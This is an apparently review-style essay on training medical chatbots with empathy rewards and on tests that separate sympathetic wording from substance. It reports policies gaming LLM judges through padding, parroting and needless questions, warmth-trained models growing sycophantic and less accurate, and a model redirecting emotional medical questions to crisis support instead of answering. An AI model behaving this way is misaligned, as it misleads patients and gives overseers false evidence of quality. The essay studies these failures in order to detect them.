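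The other change, which also delayed the hacking, was to make the reward binary, giving 1 if the reply probably beat the reference and 0 if it didn't. Zhang and colleagues think it works because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give a calibrated probability. Another possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose four replies have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of beating the reference, and the differences come only from length. As continuous rewards, these give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the update favours the longest reply. As binary rewards, all four are 1, so the policy learns nothing from them, even if the fourth reply really was the best and should have been reinforced.

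Neither change prevented the hacking altogether. The generative judge used both a reference and a binary reward, so part of its advantage may come from those choices rather than its written reasoning. It also generalised poorly, with accuracy falling from 93.3% to 69.0% on replies from a model it hadn't seen in training, below the scalar model's 78.3%. This is a concern because a policy's replies change during training.

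A companion model can get better at comforting people while getting worse at keeping track of what they told it. The finished companion succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated emotional conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. But on the team's private test of basic conversational skills, which include remembering what the user said earlier, its score fell from 45.45 to 34.55. The drop came while the model was learning to copy example conversations, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of it.

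### Counterfeit listening

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that a model learned to imitate listening even though listening was not a training objective. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. The model wrote 16 candidate replies at a time, and another copy of the same model judged each against what the person had said. The reward was the sum of a score for similar meaning and a score for including all the same information.

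The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies got worse. Two people compared the model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's replies 36.5% of the time before it was trained against the judge, and never afterward.

The policy learned to write overly long replies, restate details of the conversation needlessly, ask unnecessary clarifying questions and repeat recent turns word for word. It sometimes put several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned others.

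The paper doesn't explain why each trick worked, but the reward suggests a reason. The policy had no access to the real reply, so repeating everything that had come up was an easy way to include whatever that reply might mention. Offering several replies at once would work similarly.

These behaviours only imitate listening, because the chatbot repeats what patients say and asks them questions without using the information. For example, a chatbot might tell the woman with the tablets, "So you get dizzy when you stand up, and last week you fell. Can you tell me more about that?" This reply could earn credit for both a reflection and a question, even if the chatbot would give the same advice whatever she answered. "Did you fall just after standing up?" is a better question because a yes would suggest that the tablets caused the fall.

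Imitations of listening and empathy would probably earn even higher scores if the reward had separate items for questions and acknowledgement, as the repeated empathetic statements in early versions of Doctor-R1 suggest.

Gandhi and colleagues report that all these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. This is encouraging, but the policy learned its tricks against the small judge, and a policy trained against Opus might have found different ones. The strange replies from the Echo-N1 project also fooled several leading models.

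Checking the small judge beforehand would not have revealed the problem. On 100 samples, its scores correlated with Opus's at more than 0.5 for both parts of the reward. As with the scalar model in Echo-N1, agreement on existing replies didn't predict how well the judge would score new replies that the policy produced during training.

### Warmer and less accurate

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that warmth can make models less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every ChatGPT reply in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, to copy the rewritten replies.

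The researchers tested each model before and after training on questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They took the medical questions from MedQA, a set of exam questions, and reworded them as if someone were asking about a relative.

Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract that error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher after warmth training. The average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points, so that range appears to describe particular models and conditions. Of the four tasks, the medical one had the largest increase, at 8.6 points.

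What else the user wrote also mattered. The researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the chatbot or stakes to each question, and in some versions a wrong answer that the user believed:

| Message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with deference to the chatbot | 5.2 points |
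| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Adding false beliefs also made the original models less accurate, but the warm models' accuracy fell more. This is bad for medicine, where people are often upset and may have misunderstood their illness. The man who refuses insulin because of his aunt's amputation could easily express both grief and a false belief in one message.

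Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so training on those conversations did not by itself cause the warm models' additional errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.43-point increase in errors to 6.99.

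A developer who ran only the general tests would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example replies, without a reward model, so it can't show how much a reward for warmth would reduce accuracy. It does suggest that a model can pick up errors along with a warm style even when its examples are meant to be accurate, though the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten examples by hand. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because it reinforces any agreeable falsehood that scores well. But a reward can also penalise falsehoods, which copying examples can't do.

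### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that fine-tuning on ordinary chat may damage a model whatever its tone. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on several versions. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies and another used warm rewrites. The models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy:

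| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical exam | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama, common falsehoods | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen, medical exam | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen, common falsehoods | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek, medical exam | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| DeepSeek, common falsehoods | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy loss comes from training on data unlike the test questions. This is a good reason not to attribute every drop after warmth training to warmth, especially in small models. But it doesn't fully explain the *Nature* result, because the models in that study mostly kept their general abilities, and those trained to be cold on the same conversations mostly kept their accuracy. The new comparison also used multiple-choice questions for both tests in the table, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues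 had the models answer in their own words, which leaves more room to soften or avoid a correction. The new comparison also did not repeat the test in which sadness widened the gap between the original and warm models.

The two studies disagree about emotional messages. When Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to test questions, the models became somewhat more honest and slightly less sycophantic, but their medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases. The original Llama model, which had no warmth training, saw its score fall from 43% to 29%. It sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by recommending crisis support instead of answering.

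### Training for both

Training a chatbot to be warm doesn't always make it less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, with every reply written in a warm tone. The models' medical exam scores changed by no more than 2 points.

These models may have kept their accuracy partly because they changed less. On CounselBench, where an LLM judge rates replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, this training raised Llama's score by only 0.14, while training on the warm version of the ChatGPT data raised it by 0.81. The researchers consider CounselBench too narrow a test of empathy, and warm training gave more consistent gains on the other empathy scorers they tried.

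Another version of the same examples matched the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support, professional ones for medicine and firm ones for correcting mistakes. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models were more honest after this training than after the uniformly warm version. Qwen scored 51% with the matched version and 22% with the warm one. But the matched version did slightly worse on the medical exam, and all the models still gave in to users' opinions most of the time.

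Instructions can also help without any training. GPT-4o mini and Llama each scored higher on both the medical exam and CounselBench when told to put correctness first and warmth second than when told to be accurate and concise. Llama's exam score fell from 55% to 43% when it was told to be warm in every reply.

The choice of training examples also affects safety. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote conversations so that users were disagreeable and the chatbot stayed warm while calming them down. Models trained on these conversations were less likely to comply with harmful requests than models trained on ordinary warm replies. The study didn't test whether the models' medical facts were right, but the rewritten conversations at least gave them examples of being warm to difficult people without giving in.

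Only one small experiment, by Shi and colleagues, tests an empathy reward directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages. The model wrote an analysis of the user before replying. An LLM judge scored whether the analysis captured the user's point of view, how well the reply expressed empathy, and whether the reply met the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply when one score is low. It also included a length penalty and a smaller score for general quality. As part of that quality score, the judge rated accuracy without a correct answer to check against.

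The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its medical exam score rose from 61% to 63%, but general knowledge fell from 35% to 29% and honesty from 26% to 20%. This was one run of one model, and the honesty test has only 125 questions, so a fall of 6 points is seven or eight answers. The general knowledge test accepts only exact matches, so it may mark correct but wordier answers wrong. The experiment suggests that an empathy reward won't protect honesty unless the developer measures honesty separately, but it provides no evidence that the reward harms medical knowledge.

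The results for Doctor-R1, which was also rewarded for accuracy, are somewhat reassuring. Its emergency-referral score was almost the same with and without the weights on empathy and humility.

### When users prefer agreement

Learning the reward from users' ratings brings back the risk of sycophancy, because people often like being told that they are right. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports a finding by Sharma and colleagues that replies matching a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. Training a model to earn those ratings could make it less truthful.

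The review also describes a 2026 study in *Science* that tested 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The review concludes that users' short-term satisfaction and their later social judgements can move in opposite directions. A rating collected straight after the reply would record only the satisfaction.

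The participants were not patients asking for medical advice, but patients also ask chatbots to approve of what they have done. The woman who skips her tablets might ask whether she was right to stop, and many users would probably rather hear yes than be told to ring the prescriber.

If three out of four people in the insulin patient's position prefer a reply that respects his refusal to one that gently corrects his belief, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the respectful reply a score 1.1 points higher. Whenever the policy writes both kinds of reply to a similar message, GRPO will then make the agreeable one more likely. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

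Resistance to pressure also seems to vary with the situation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) had users push back increasingly hard against ten models in medical conversations, and that how well the models resisted depended on the clinical task. A chatbot that refuses to endorse an unnecessary antibiotic might still give in to pressure about insulin.

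Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. A veto on inaccurate replies would stop the chatbot from agreeing that insulin caused a patient's aunt to lose her foot. But the chatbot could still say how frightening that must have been without correcting the patient's belief. To prevent this, the reward should also give credit for correcting the belief, and clinicians should decide when a correction is called for.

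## Tests that separate wording from substance

Rewarding a chatbot for correcting a false belief only works if the reward model or LLM judge can recognise a correction. A developer can test this by changing one thing in a reply or the patient's message and checking whether the score changes as it should. Researchers already use some of these tests on general-purpose reward models. Others are proposals based on the failures of Doctor-R1 and similar projects, and developers would need to validate these on medical conversations before relying on them.

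### Adding sympathy without changing the content

The simplest test is to add a sympathetic sentence to a reply and compare the scores before and after. For example, one reply recommends a pill box to the woman who fell in her kitchen. If adding "I'm so sorry you're going through this" raises its score as much as replacing the pill box with advice to ring the prescriber, the score mostly reflects wording.

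For larger changes, a language model has to rewrite the reply, which may alter other things too. To limit this problem, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model exaggerate one feature of a reply, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared these two versions, which differed mainly in that feature because both had been through the rewriting model.

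One study tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 pairs of responses for each feature and three human judgements per pair. One response in each pair exaggerated the feature. Skew is how often a model scores the exaggerated response higher, and miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. Miscalibration is the stricter measure. If people choose the exaggerated response in five pairs out of ten and the model chooses it in the other five, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on all ten pairs.

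Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of response pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness and jargon. Vagueness is the feature closest to stock sympathy, which is hard to fault because it would suit anybody. But the questions weren't medical, and each conversation had only one turn.

Extending the method to sympathy would be a small step, but it is still a proposal. It is harder to decide how large a change in score to tolerate. Even if the extra sentence adds only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises a reply's advantage under GRPO by a full unit when the policy's replies to the same message have a standard deviation of 0.03, as they typically might. The developer should compare the change with the spread of scores among replies to the same message. It's also worth running the test in reverse, by deleting the explanation of the life-expectancy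 figure from the physician's reply and keeping the sympathy. The score should fall much further than it does when the sympathy is deleted.

Passing shows only that the score doesn't depend on the phrases tested, and a policy may find others that raise it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a phrase is planted in the training data. The researchers trained reward models on pairs of replies after adding the same sycophantic opening to preferred replies with probability 0.8 and to rejected ones with probability 0.2. If the two draws are independent, only the preferred reply has the opening in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one has it in 4%. At those odds of 16 to 1, a Bradley–Terry model that used only the phrase would add about 2.8 points to the score of a reply containing it. The researchers' own reward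 model was much less sensitive to such features than the standard ones. A developer could plant a stock sentence of sympathy in the same way to test how readily a reward model learns to reward it.

### Repairing the reward model with counterfactual pairs

Some of the bias comes from the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train their reward models. When only one of two replies used a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

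They fix this by adding training pairs that break the pattern. They take a pair in which neither reply has the feature, rewrite the rejected reply to include it, and keep the ranking. For the woman with the tablets, the preferred reply would tell her to ring the prescriber, and the rejected one would recommend a pill box after three sentences of sympathy. The reward model then has to learn that adding sympathy doesn't change which reply is better.

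This lowered the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and cut the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, but by only 3.4 points for length.

For sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did. A developer could easily make the same mistake with sympathy. If the sympathetic reply is marked as worse in every new pair, the reward model may learn to penalise sympathy, so some pairs need sympathy in the better reply or in both.

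In the new pairs, the preferred reply was already better before the feature was added, so the model can often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about that feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a reply with an altered version of itself. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites the reply to improve or worsen one of them.

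Damaging a reply often shortens it too, so the reward model might learn about length. To prevent this, the researchers also show it the same two replies under an unrelated question and label them a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the penalty for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta) + \log \text{sigmoid}(-\Delta)\big]$$

The logistic pairwise loss, averaged over both possible preference labels, is smallest when the two scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. For example, the pair could be the physician's reply to the coarctation patient with and without the explanation of the figure of 35. As a response to the patient's message, the full version should score higher. If the message is instead a question about fasting before a cholesterol test, neither version is useful, and a model that still scores the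 longer one higher must be responding to something other than relevance.

The researchers trained three base models in two ways each and measured how often the resulting models scored the better of two replies higher on RewardBench, a standard test. The best, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged 87.8%, against 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The gains over RRM came mostly from safety and reasoning. Compared with RRM, accuracy on difficult chat rose in three of the six cases and fell in three, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly in five. These two categories are the closest to a conversation with a patient. All six models beat ordinary training on difficult chat, so the method probably helps there, but the chat results aren't evidence that it beats the alternatives.

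*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates the intention behind a prompt from features of a reply that don't depend on context, and trains the reward model to favour replies that match the intention. This is close to rewarding understanding. However, the "intention" is a list of numbers that the model derives from the prompt, and nobody can read it to check whether it includes the patient's fear.

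An explicit rubric doesn't remove the problem, but it makes the problem visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted weights for a set of written criteria to the preferences of a language model instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The researchers penalised the criterion and also suggest fixing the signs of weights in advance. A developer who fits weights to patients' choices could likewise let the weight on understanding vary but not fall below zero.

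### Length and format

Published studies already control for length. An evaluator can pad a reply with sentences that add nothing, turn its paragraphs into a list, or compare scores only among replies of similar length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* plots the average score for each band of length. On mathematics problems, the ordinary reward models gave longer answers clearly lower scores, so developers shouldn't assume they know whether a reward model favors long or short replies. Format can also hide a lack of substance. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than chance once the style of the replies no longer indicated the right answer.

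Some messages need a long answer, so *BiasReducer* (2026) instructs its judge to flag a long answer only when the request doesn't warrant the length. A full explanation for the coarctation patient should pass, but four paragraphs on fasting before a cholesterol test shouldn't. Deciding what a request warrants still takes judgement, so it is useful to run the padding test as well.

Correcting one bias may strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

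$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda = 4$, every extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 4 points. The replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had changed, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same throughout. A medical chatbot trained to be brief could also become more confident and less accurate, because "you'll be fine" takes fewer words than an honest account of the odds.

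Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show the bias had been removed rather than moved. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can show this, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply, because the set doesn't include what the policy will write after training on the repaired reward. They recommend trying a repair on at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For a medical chatbot, the list should also include false reassurance.

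### Scoring a reply against another patient's message

A more direct test of listening is to score a reply as if it answered someone else's message. If the reply depends on what the original patient said, its score should drop. This message-swap test is a proposal. The Echo-N1 and Empathy-R1 projects used mismatched conversations to train their judges, and the tied pairs in Srivastava and colleagues' method are similar, but the proposed test would evaluate a judge that already exists.

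Suppose a judge gives two replies these invented scores:

| Reply | Patient's own message | Another patient's message | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Reply A keeps more than nine-tenths of its score when it is paired with the wrong person's message, so nearly all of its credit comes from wording that could suit anyone. Reply B loses more than half of its score, so most of its credit came from details specific to the person. A policy trained on this judge would still move towards replies like A, because A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.72.

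There is a trap when the scorer is a reward model fitted to preferences. People only ever compare replies to the same message, so, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, the data leave the model free to add a different constant to the scores for each message. Reply B might have dropped to 0.30 because every reply to the second patient scores 0.42 lower. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a reply to the second message as well. With messages 1 and 2 and the reply written for each, the specific credit is

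$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(1,1) + r(2,2) - r(1,2) - r(2,1)\big]$$

where $r(1,2)$ is the score of the second patient's reply under the first patient's message. Any constant that applies to all replies to one message cancels out. Suppose the second reply scores 0.70 under its own message and 0.25 under the first. Then $S$ is ½(0.72 + 0.70 − 0.25 − 0.30), or about 0.44, and the specific credit is real. If the second reply had instead scored 0.30 under its own message and 0.72 under the first, $S$ would be zero. An LLM judge with a fixed scale should suffer less from this, but the formula is cheap insurance.

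A reward model may well fail such tests. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the entire question from reasoning problems generally changed scores less than removing other parts of the input, so the models could apparently score a solution without the question it was meant to answer.

How hard the test is depends on the second message. A judge can tell just by matching words that a reply about coarctation doesn't answer a question about insulin. A better swap changes one detail. For example, the woman with the tablets might say that she skips them because of the cost, with no dizziness and no fall. Advice to report a fall should then lose most of its score.

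A reply can pass this test and still be wrong, as with Empathy-R1's measure of closeness. A policy could also earn credit for being specific by adding the patient's details to a generic answer.

### Two checks on the coarctation replies

An evaluator can apply the message swap to the two forum replies by hand, using an imagined second patient who is also 28 and anxious, with the same cold feet and numb leg. This patient's family doctor has mentioned coarctation, but there has been no referral, and the patient hasn't read about life expectancy.

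ChatGPT's reply suits this second patient better than the person it answered. The definition, the other possible causes of the symptoms and the remarks about surgery apply equally well, and the recommendation to see a cardiologist is now useful. The physician's explanation of a frightening statistic would make little sense to someone who hadn't seen it. A good judge should therefore lower the physician's score after the swap and leave ChatGPT's the same or raise it. A judge that lowered both scores equally would probably be reacting to a general mismatch.

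For the second check, the evaluator lists what the writer disclosed and looks for anything in the reply that conflicts with it. ChatGPT's reply fails because it contradicts what the writer said about the cardiologist, and the physician's fails because it contradicts what the writer said about high blood pressure. The physician's mistake doesn't change the advice, but it might make a worried reader wonder whether the physician had read the rest of the message carefully.

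The physician's reply does clearly better in the swap, and the second check shows faults in both replies, which is a good reason not to rely on either test alone.

### Requiring sympathy to be specific

A judge can withhold credit for an empathic sentence unless it names something the patient said. The judge copies each such sentence beside the patient's words that it responds to, and a short program confirms that those words appear in the patient's message. If a patient described lying on the kitchen floor, "Lying on the kitchen floor must have been frightening" would earn credit, but "I'm so sorry you're going through this" would not, because it mentions no detail from the message.

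The full procedure is a proposal, but parts of it are in use. *EmplifAI* has its LLM judge score general empathy separately from empathy for the patient's particular emotion. Shi and colleagues instruct their judge to give generic sympathy 2 out of 5 for empathy and to reserve a 5 for "emotionally precise" replies. They also tell it not to confuse empathy with correctness, safety or detail. This helps researchers measure empathy on its own, but if the score were used as a training reward, a precise and moving endorsement of the insulin patient's mistake could get full marks. The rule about quoting doesn't test accuracy either, so both need a separate check for it.

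A brief, conventional expression of sympathy can be all a patient needs. Suppose a man writes that his wife died last night and asks how to cancel her scan. "I'm so sorry for your loss" followed by the phone number is a good reply, and dwelling on details of the death could be intrusive. A strict version of the rule would train the chatbot to leave out even this ordinary courtesy. A developer can avoid this by giving a small, fixed credit for one conventional acknowledgement and nothing extra for a second. Once all the policy's replies include an acknowledgement, GRPO cancels out the credit, and the credit creates no pressure for more.

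The credit should apply only when the message calls for sympathy, which is hard to judge. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators without medical backgrounds judge this for 1,296 real questions to doctors. The annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.52 on whether the reply should express warmth or concern, and 0.40 on whether it should show understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances. GPT-4o reached 0.61 and 0.66 against the human labels, but only on questions where the two annotators had agreed, which excludes the ones that were hard to judge.

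The examples in the guidelines show why people disagree. "Should I be concerned?", from someone whose ankle swelled after a long walk, is listed as a purely practical question, and "I am wondering if I should see a doctor" as distressing uncertainty. Many readers would swap these labels. Because such labels are unreliable, only a little credit should depend on them.

The other objection is that demanding specifics rewards parroting. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment supports this, since its policy learned to repeat what people had said. Restatement would also be a poor way to rank replies, because it can't distinguish the good ones if every reply in a group restates something. Gueorguieva and colleagues found at least one restatement of the person's situation in every reply from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, and in 97% of Qwen's.

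I think an evaluator should delete the sentences that only repeat the patient's words, then run the message swap on the rest. In the reply "You get dizzy when you stand up, and last week you fell. A pill box can help you remember your tablets," only the pill box advice would remain, and it would suit anyone who forgets their medicine. Advice to ring the prescriber about the dizziness would still be specific to this patient. An accurate restatement deserves some credit, but only once for each detail.

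### Whether the conversation changes the advice

Judges often score a question on how it is asked. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), which evaluates how medical chatbots question patients, has judges score empathy on whether the questions are respectful, gently phrased and reassuring. A chatbot could score 5 out of 5 for empathy by gently asking for information the patient has already given.

To test whether a question is useful, an evaluator can list the facts known before it and check whether the answer adds one that bears on the decision. Murphy and Saenz's entropy credit does this with probabilities, but a clinician's checklist would work when the probabilities are unknown. The evaluator then rewinds the conversation, has the simulated patient give a different answer, and lets the chatbot continue. The woman could say that she fell just after standing up, or that she tripped over the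 cat. If the chatbot recommends a pill box in both cases, her answer made no difference to its recommendation.

This proposed replay test should check whether *any* plausible answer to a question would change the advice, because the answer a patient actually gives to a sensible question often changes nothing. Asking a patient whether she hit her head is worthwhile even if she didn't. A policy could pass the test by changing its advice at random, so a clinician has to specify in advance which answers should matter and how.

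An evaluator can run a similar test on a patient's practical constraints. One message in Randhawa and colleagues' guidelines comes from someone who has just moved to a different state, has no general practitioner and hasn't yet met a high insurance deductible. "See your GP" is useless to this person, and an expensive scan may be unaffordable. The evaluator can write the message with and without those facts and compare the replies. The advice should change, and the reply to the message with the facts shouldn't recommend anything the patient can't do. This test is also a proposal, although a rubric written for a single case can already include an item that checks for this. Doctor-R1's reply to the woman who refused a scan for privacy reasons would fail such a check, despite its high overall score.

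The easiest way to game the test is to mention the constraint and then ignore it, as in "I know you don't have a GP yet, but your GP can arrange this." A judge should therefore check whether the recommended step fits the constraint, not whether the reply acknowledges it. An emergency also overrides some constraints. If the same person had crushing chest pain, the reply should still tell them to call an ambulance, and then perhaps explain how to deal with the bill.

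Checking a chatbot's advice separately from its tone seems necessary on current evidence. NEPM's news report *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes research in which AI could write messages to patients that sounded more compassionate than doctors' messages, but it overdiagnosed and overtreated. Preum, one of the researchers, called empathy "low hanging fruit" for language models.

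### Auditing the trained chatbot

The developer can run all of these tests before training but, as Lamparth and colleagues' proof implies, has to repeat them on the trained policy's responses. Two further measures are useful at that stage.

One test measures how closely the chatbot follows a template. Gueorguieva and colleagues published the method as a way to describe a set of replies, and using it to monitor training is a proposal. The test requires two numbers, the share of replies that contain the pattern and the share of each matching reply that the pattern covers, because a short pattern matches almost anything. In the first study, their opening sequence alone matched 88 to 92% of the models' replies, but also 61% of the human ones. Only the longer versions of the pattern separated the two well.

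If both numbers rise during training, the reward is probably favouring the form of empathy rather than its substance. Penalising them would be a mistake, because the chatbot could switch to another fixed order, such as advice first and sympathy last. Counting how many different sequences the chatbot uses would reveal a fixed order, whichever one it had adopted.

Outlier detection can catch more unusual changes in a chatbot's replies. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that replies that exploited the reward were outliers in their reward model's internal representation. They measure how far each reply lies from those the chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning, adjusting for how much those earlier replies varied, and flag it if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A larger share of flagged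 replies indicates a more serious problem, and developers can stop training when the share rises. This method would probably catch a chatbot that had started to repeat the patient's message word for word. It might miss stock sympathy if the chatbot already wrote that way before reinforcement learning, because those replies would not be outliers.

The last check is to grade the finished chatbot with a judge that was not used in training. This is already common. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 compare replies picked by their reward model with replies picked by an ordinary one. The judge should come from a different family of models because, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns, a reward model can favour the style of the model it was built on. The choice of judge can matter a lot, as the CARE chatbot scored far higher with a model related to its training judge than with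 GPT-5.5.

If a gain persists when the judge model changes, it is unlikely to come from one model's quirks, but it may still come from a bias that the judges share. Bharadwaj and colleagues used models from three companies as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the sycophantic version of a reply around 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Swapping one judge for another would not have exposed this shared bias, so the final comparison needs human raters as well.

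## Evidence from real patients

A chatbot can pass all of these tests without making anyone healthier. Most studies so far used patients who were simulated, played by actors or imagined by raters, and scored what the chatbot wrote. Developers who reward empathy hope that higher scores go with better care, but testing this requires real patients.

### From human clinicians to chatbots

The hope that empathic chatbots will help patients comes from human medicine. Even Montemayor and colleagues, who reject empathic AI, think human empathy leads patients to disclose more and follow treatment more often.

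Links between doctors' empathy ratings and their patients' results are hard to interpret. A doctor with twenty minutes per patient may seem kinder and make fewer mistakes than one with ten, so the extra time could explain both the ratings and the results. Patients who are recovering may rate their doctor more generously. Randomly assigning some doctors to empathy training would deal with both problems, but the trained doctors might also ask more questions, so any improvement might come from the questions rather than the empathy.

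The result could also depend on who rates empathy. Brodeur and colleagues, who tested AMIE in a clinic, cite a meta-analysis as evidence that patients' and physicians' views of the same consultation are only weakly correlated. A benefit associated with patients' ratings of empathy may therefore not be associated with physicians' ratings.

Even if a doctor's empathy improves patients' health, a chatbot with the same empathy score might not. A busy doctor who mentions the woman's fall in her kitchen has probably read her message closely, and that attention may lead to better advice. A language model can mention the fall too and still recommend a pill box. The doctor can also change the prescription and see her again next week, while a chatbot depends on her to act on what it tells her.

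### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran their study at a primary-care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. They released a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Google funded the work and employs many of the researchers.

Adults who had booked an urgent visit chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who began the chat, 100 finished it, and the analysis included the 98 of those who also attended the visit.

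AMIE had no medical fine-tuning for this study. Its developers shaped its behaviour with prompts, so the results are not direct evidence about training with an empathy reward. But they also prompted it to listen. Before presenting any diagnosis, AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited corrections, which is the checking step in Mercer and Reynolds's definition of empathy.

In two of the unfinished chats, the patient turned out to have a concern other than the recorded reason for the visit, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study excluded both topics and so dropped these patients from the analysis, even though a listening chatbot should draw out unstated concerns like these.

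Patients gave AMIE high ratings for listening, explaining, politeness and putting them at ease. The 20 patients interviewed often called it empathetic and said its detailed questions and plain language made them feel understood. Yet fewer than half of the surveyed patients agreed that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Patients who felt listened to could still have withheld information, but the study did not measure this.

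The timing of the survey may have improved the ratings. After each chat, a supervising physician talked to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors before the patient rated AMIE. The ratings for explaining things or putting patients at ease may therefore partly reflect the physician's work.

Physicians who read the transcripts were even more positive. Three of them rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median:

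| What the physicians rated | Conversations with the top score, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| Seeking and addressing concerns | 98 |
| Showing empathy | 92 |
| Responding to emotions | 87 |
| Gathering information | 84 |

These scores reflect well on AMIE, but they can't show whether empathy is associated with better care. If every conversation gets a 5 for addressing concerns, that score can't distinguish patients who did well from those who did badly. The empathy score has nearly the same problem, since only six conversations got less than the top score.

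### Errors and a frightening possibility

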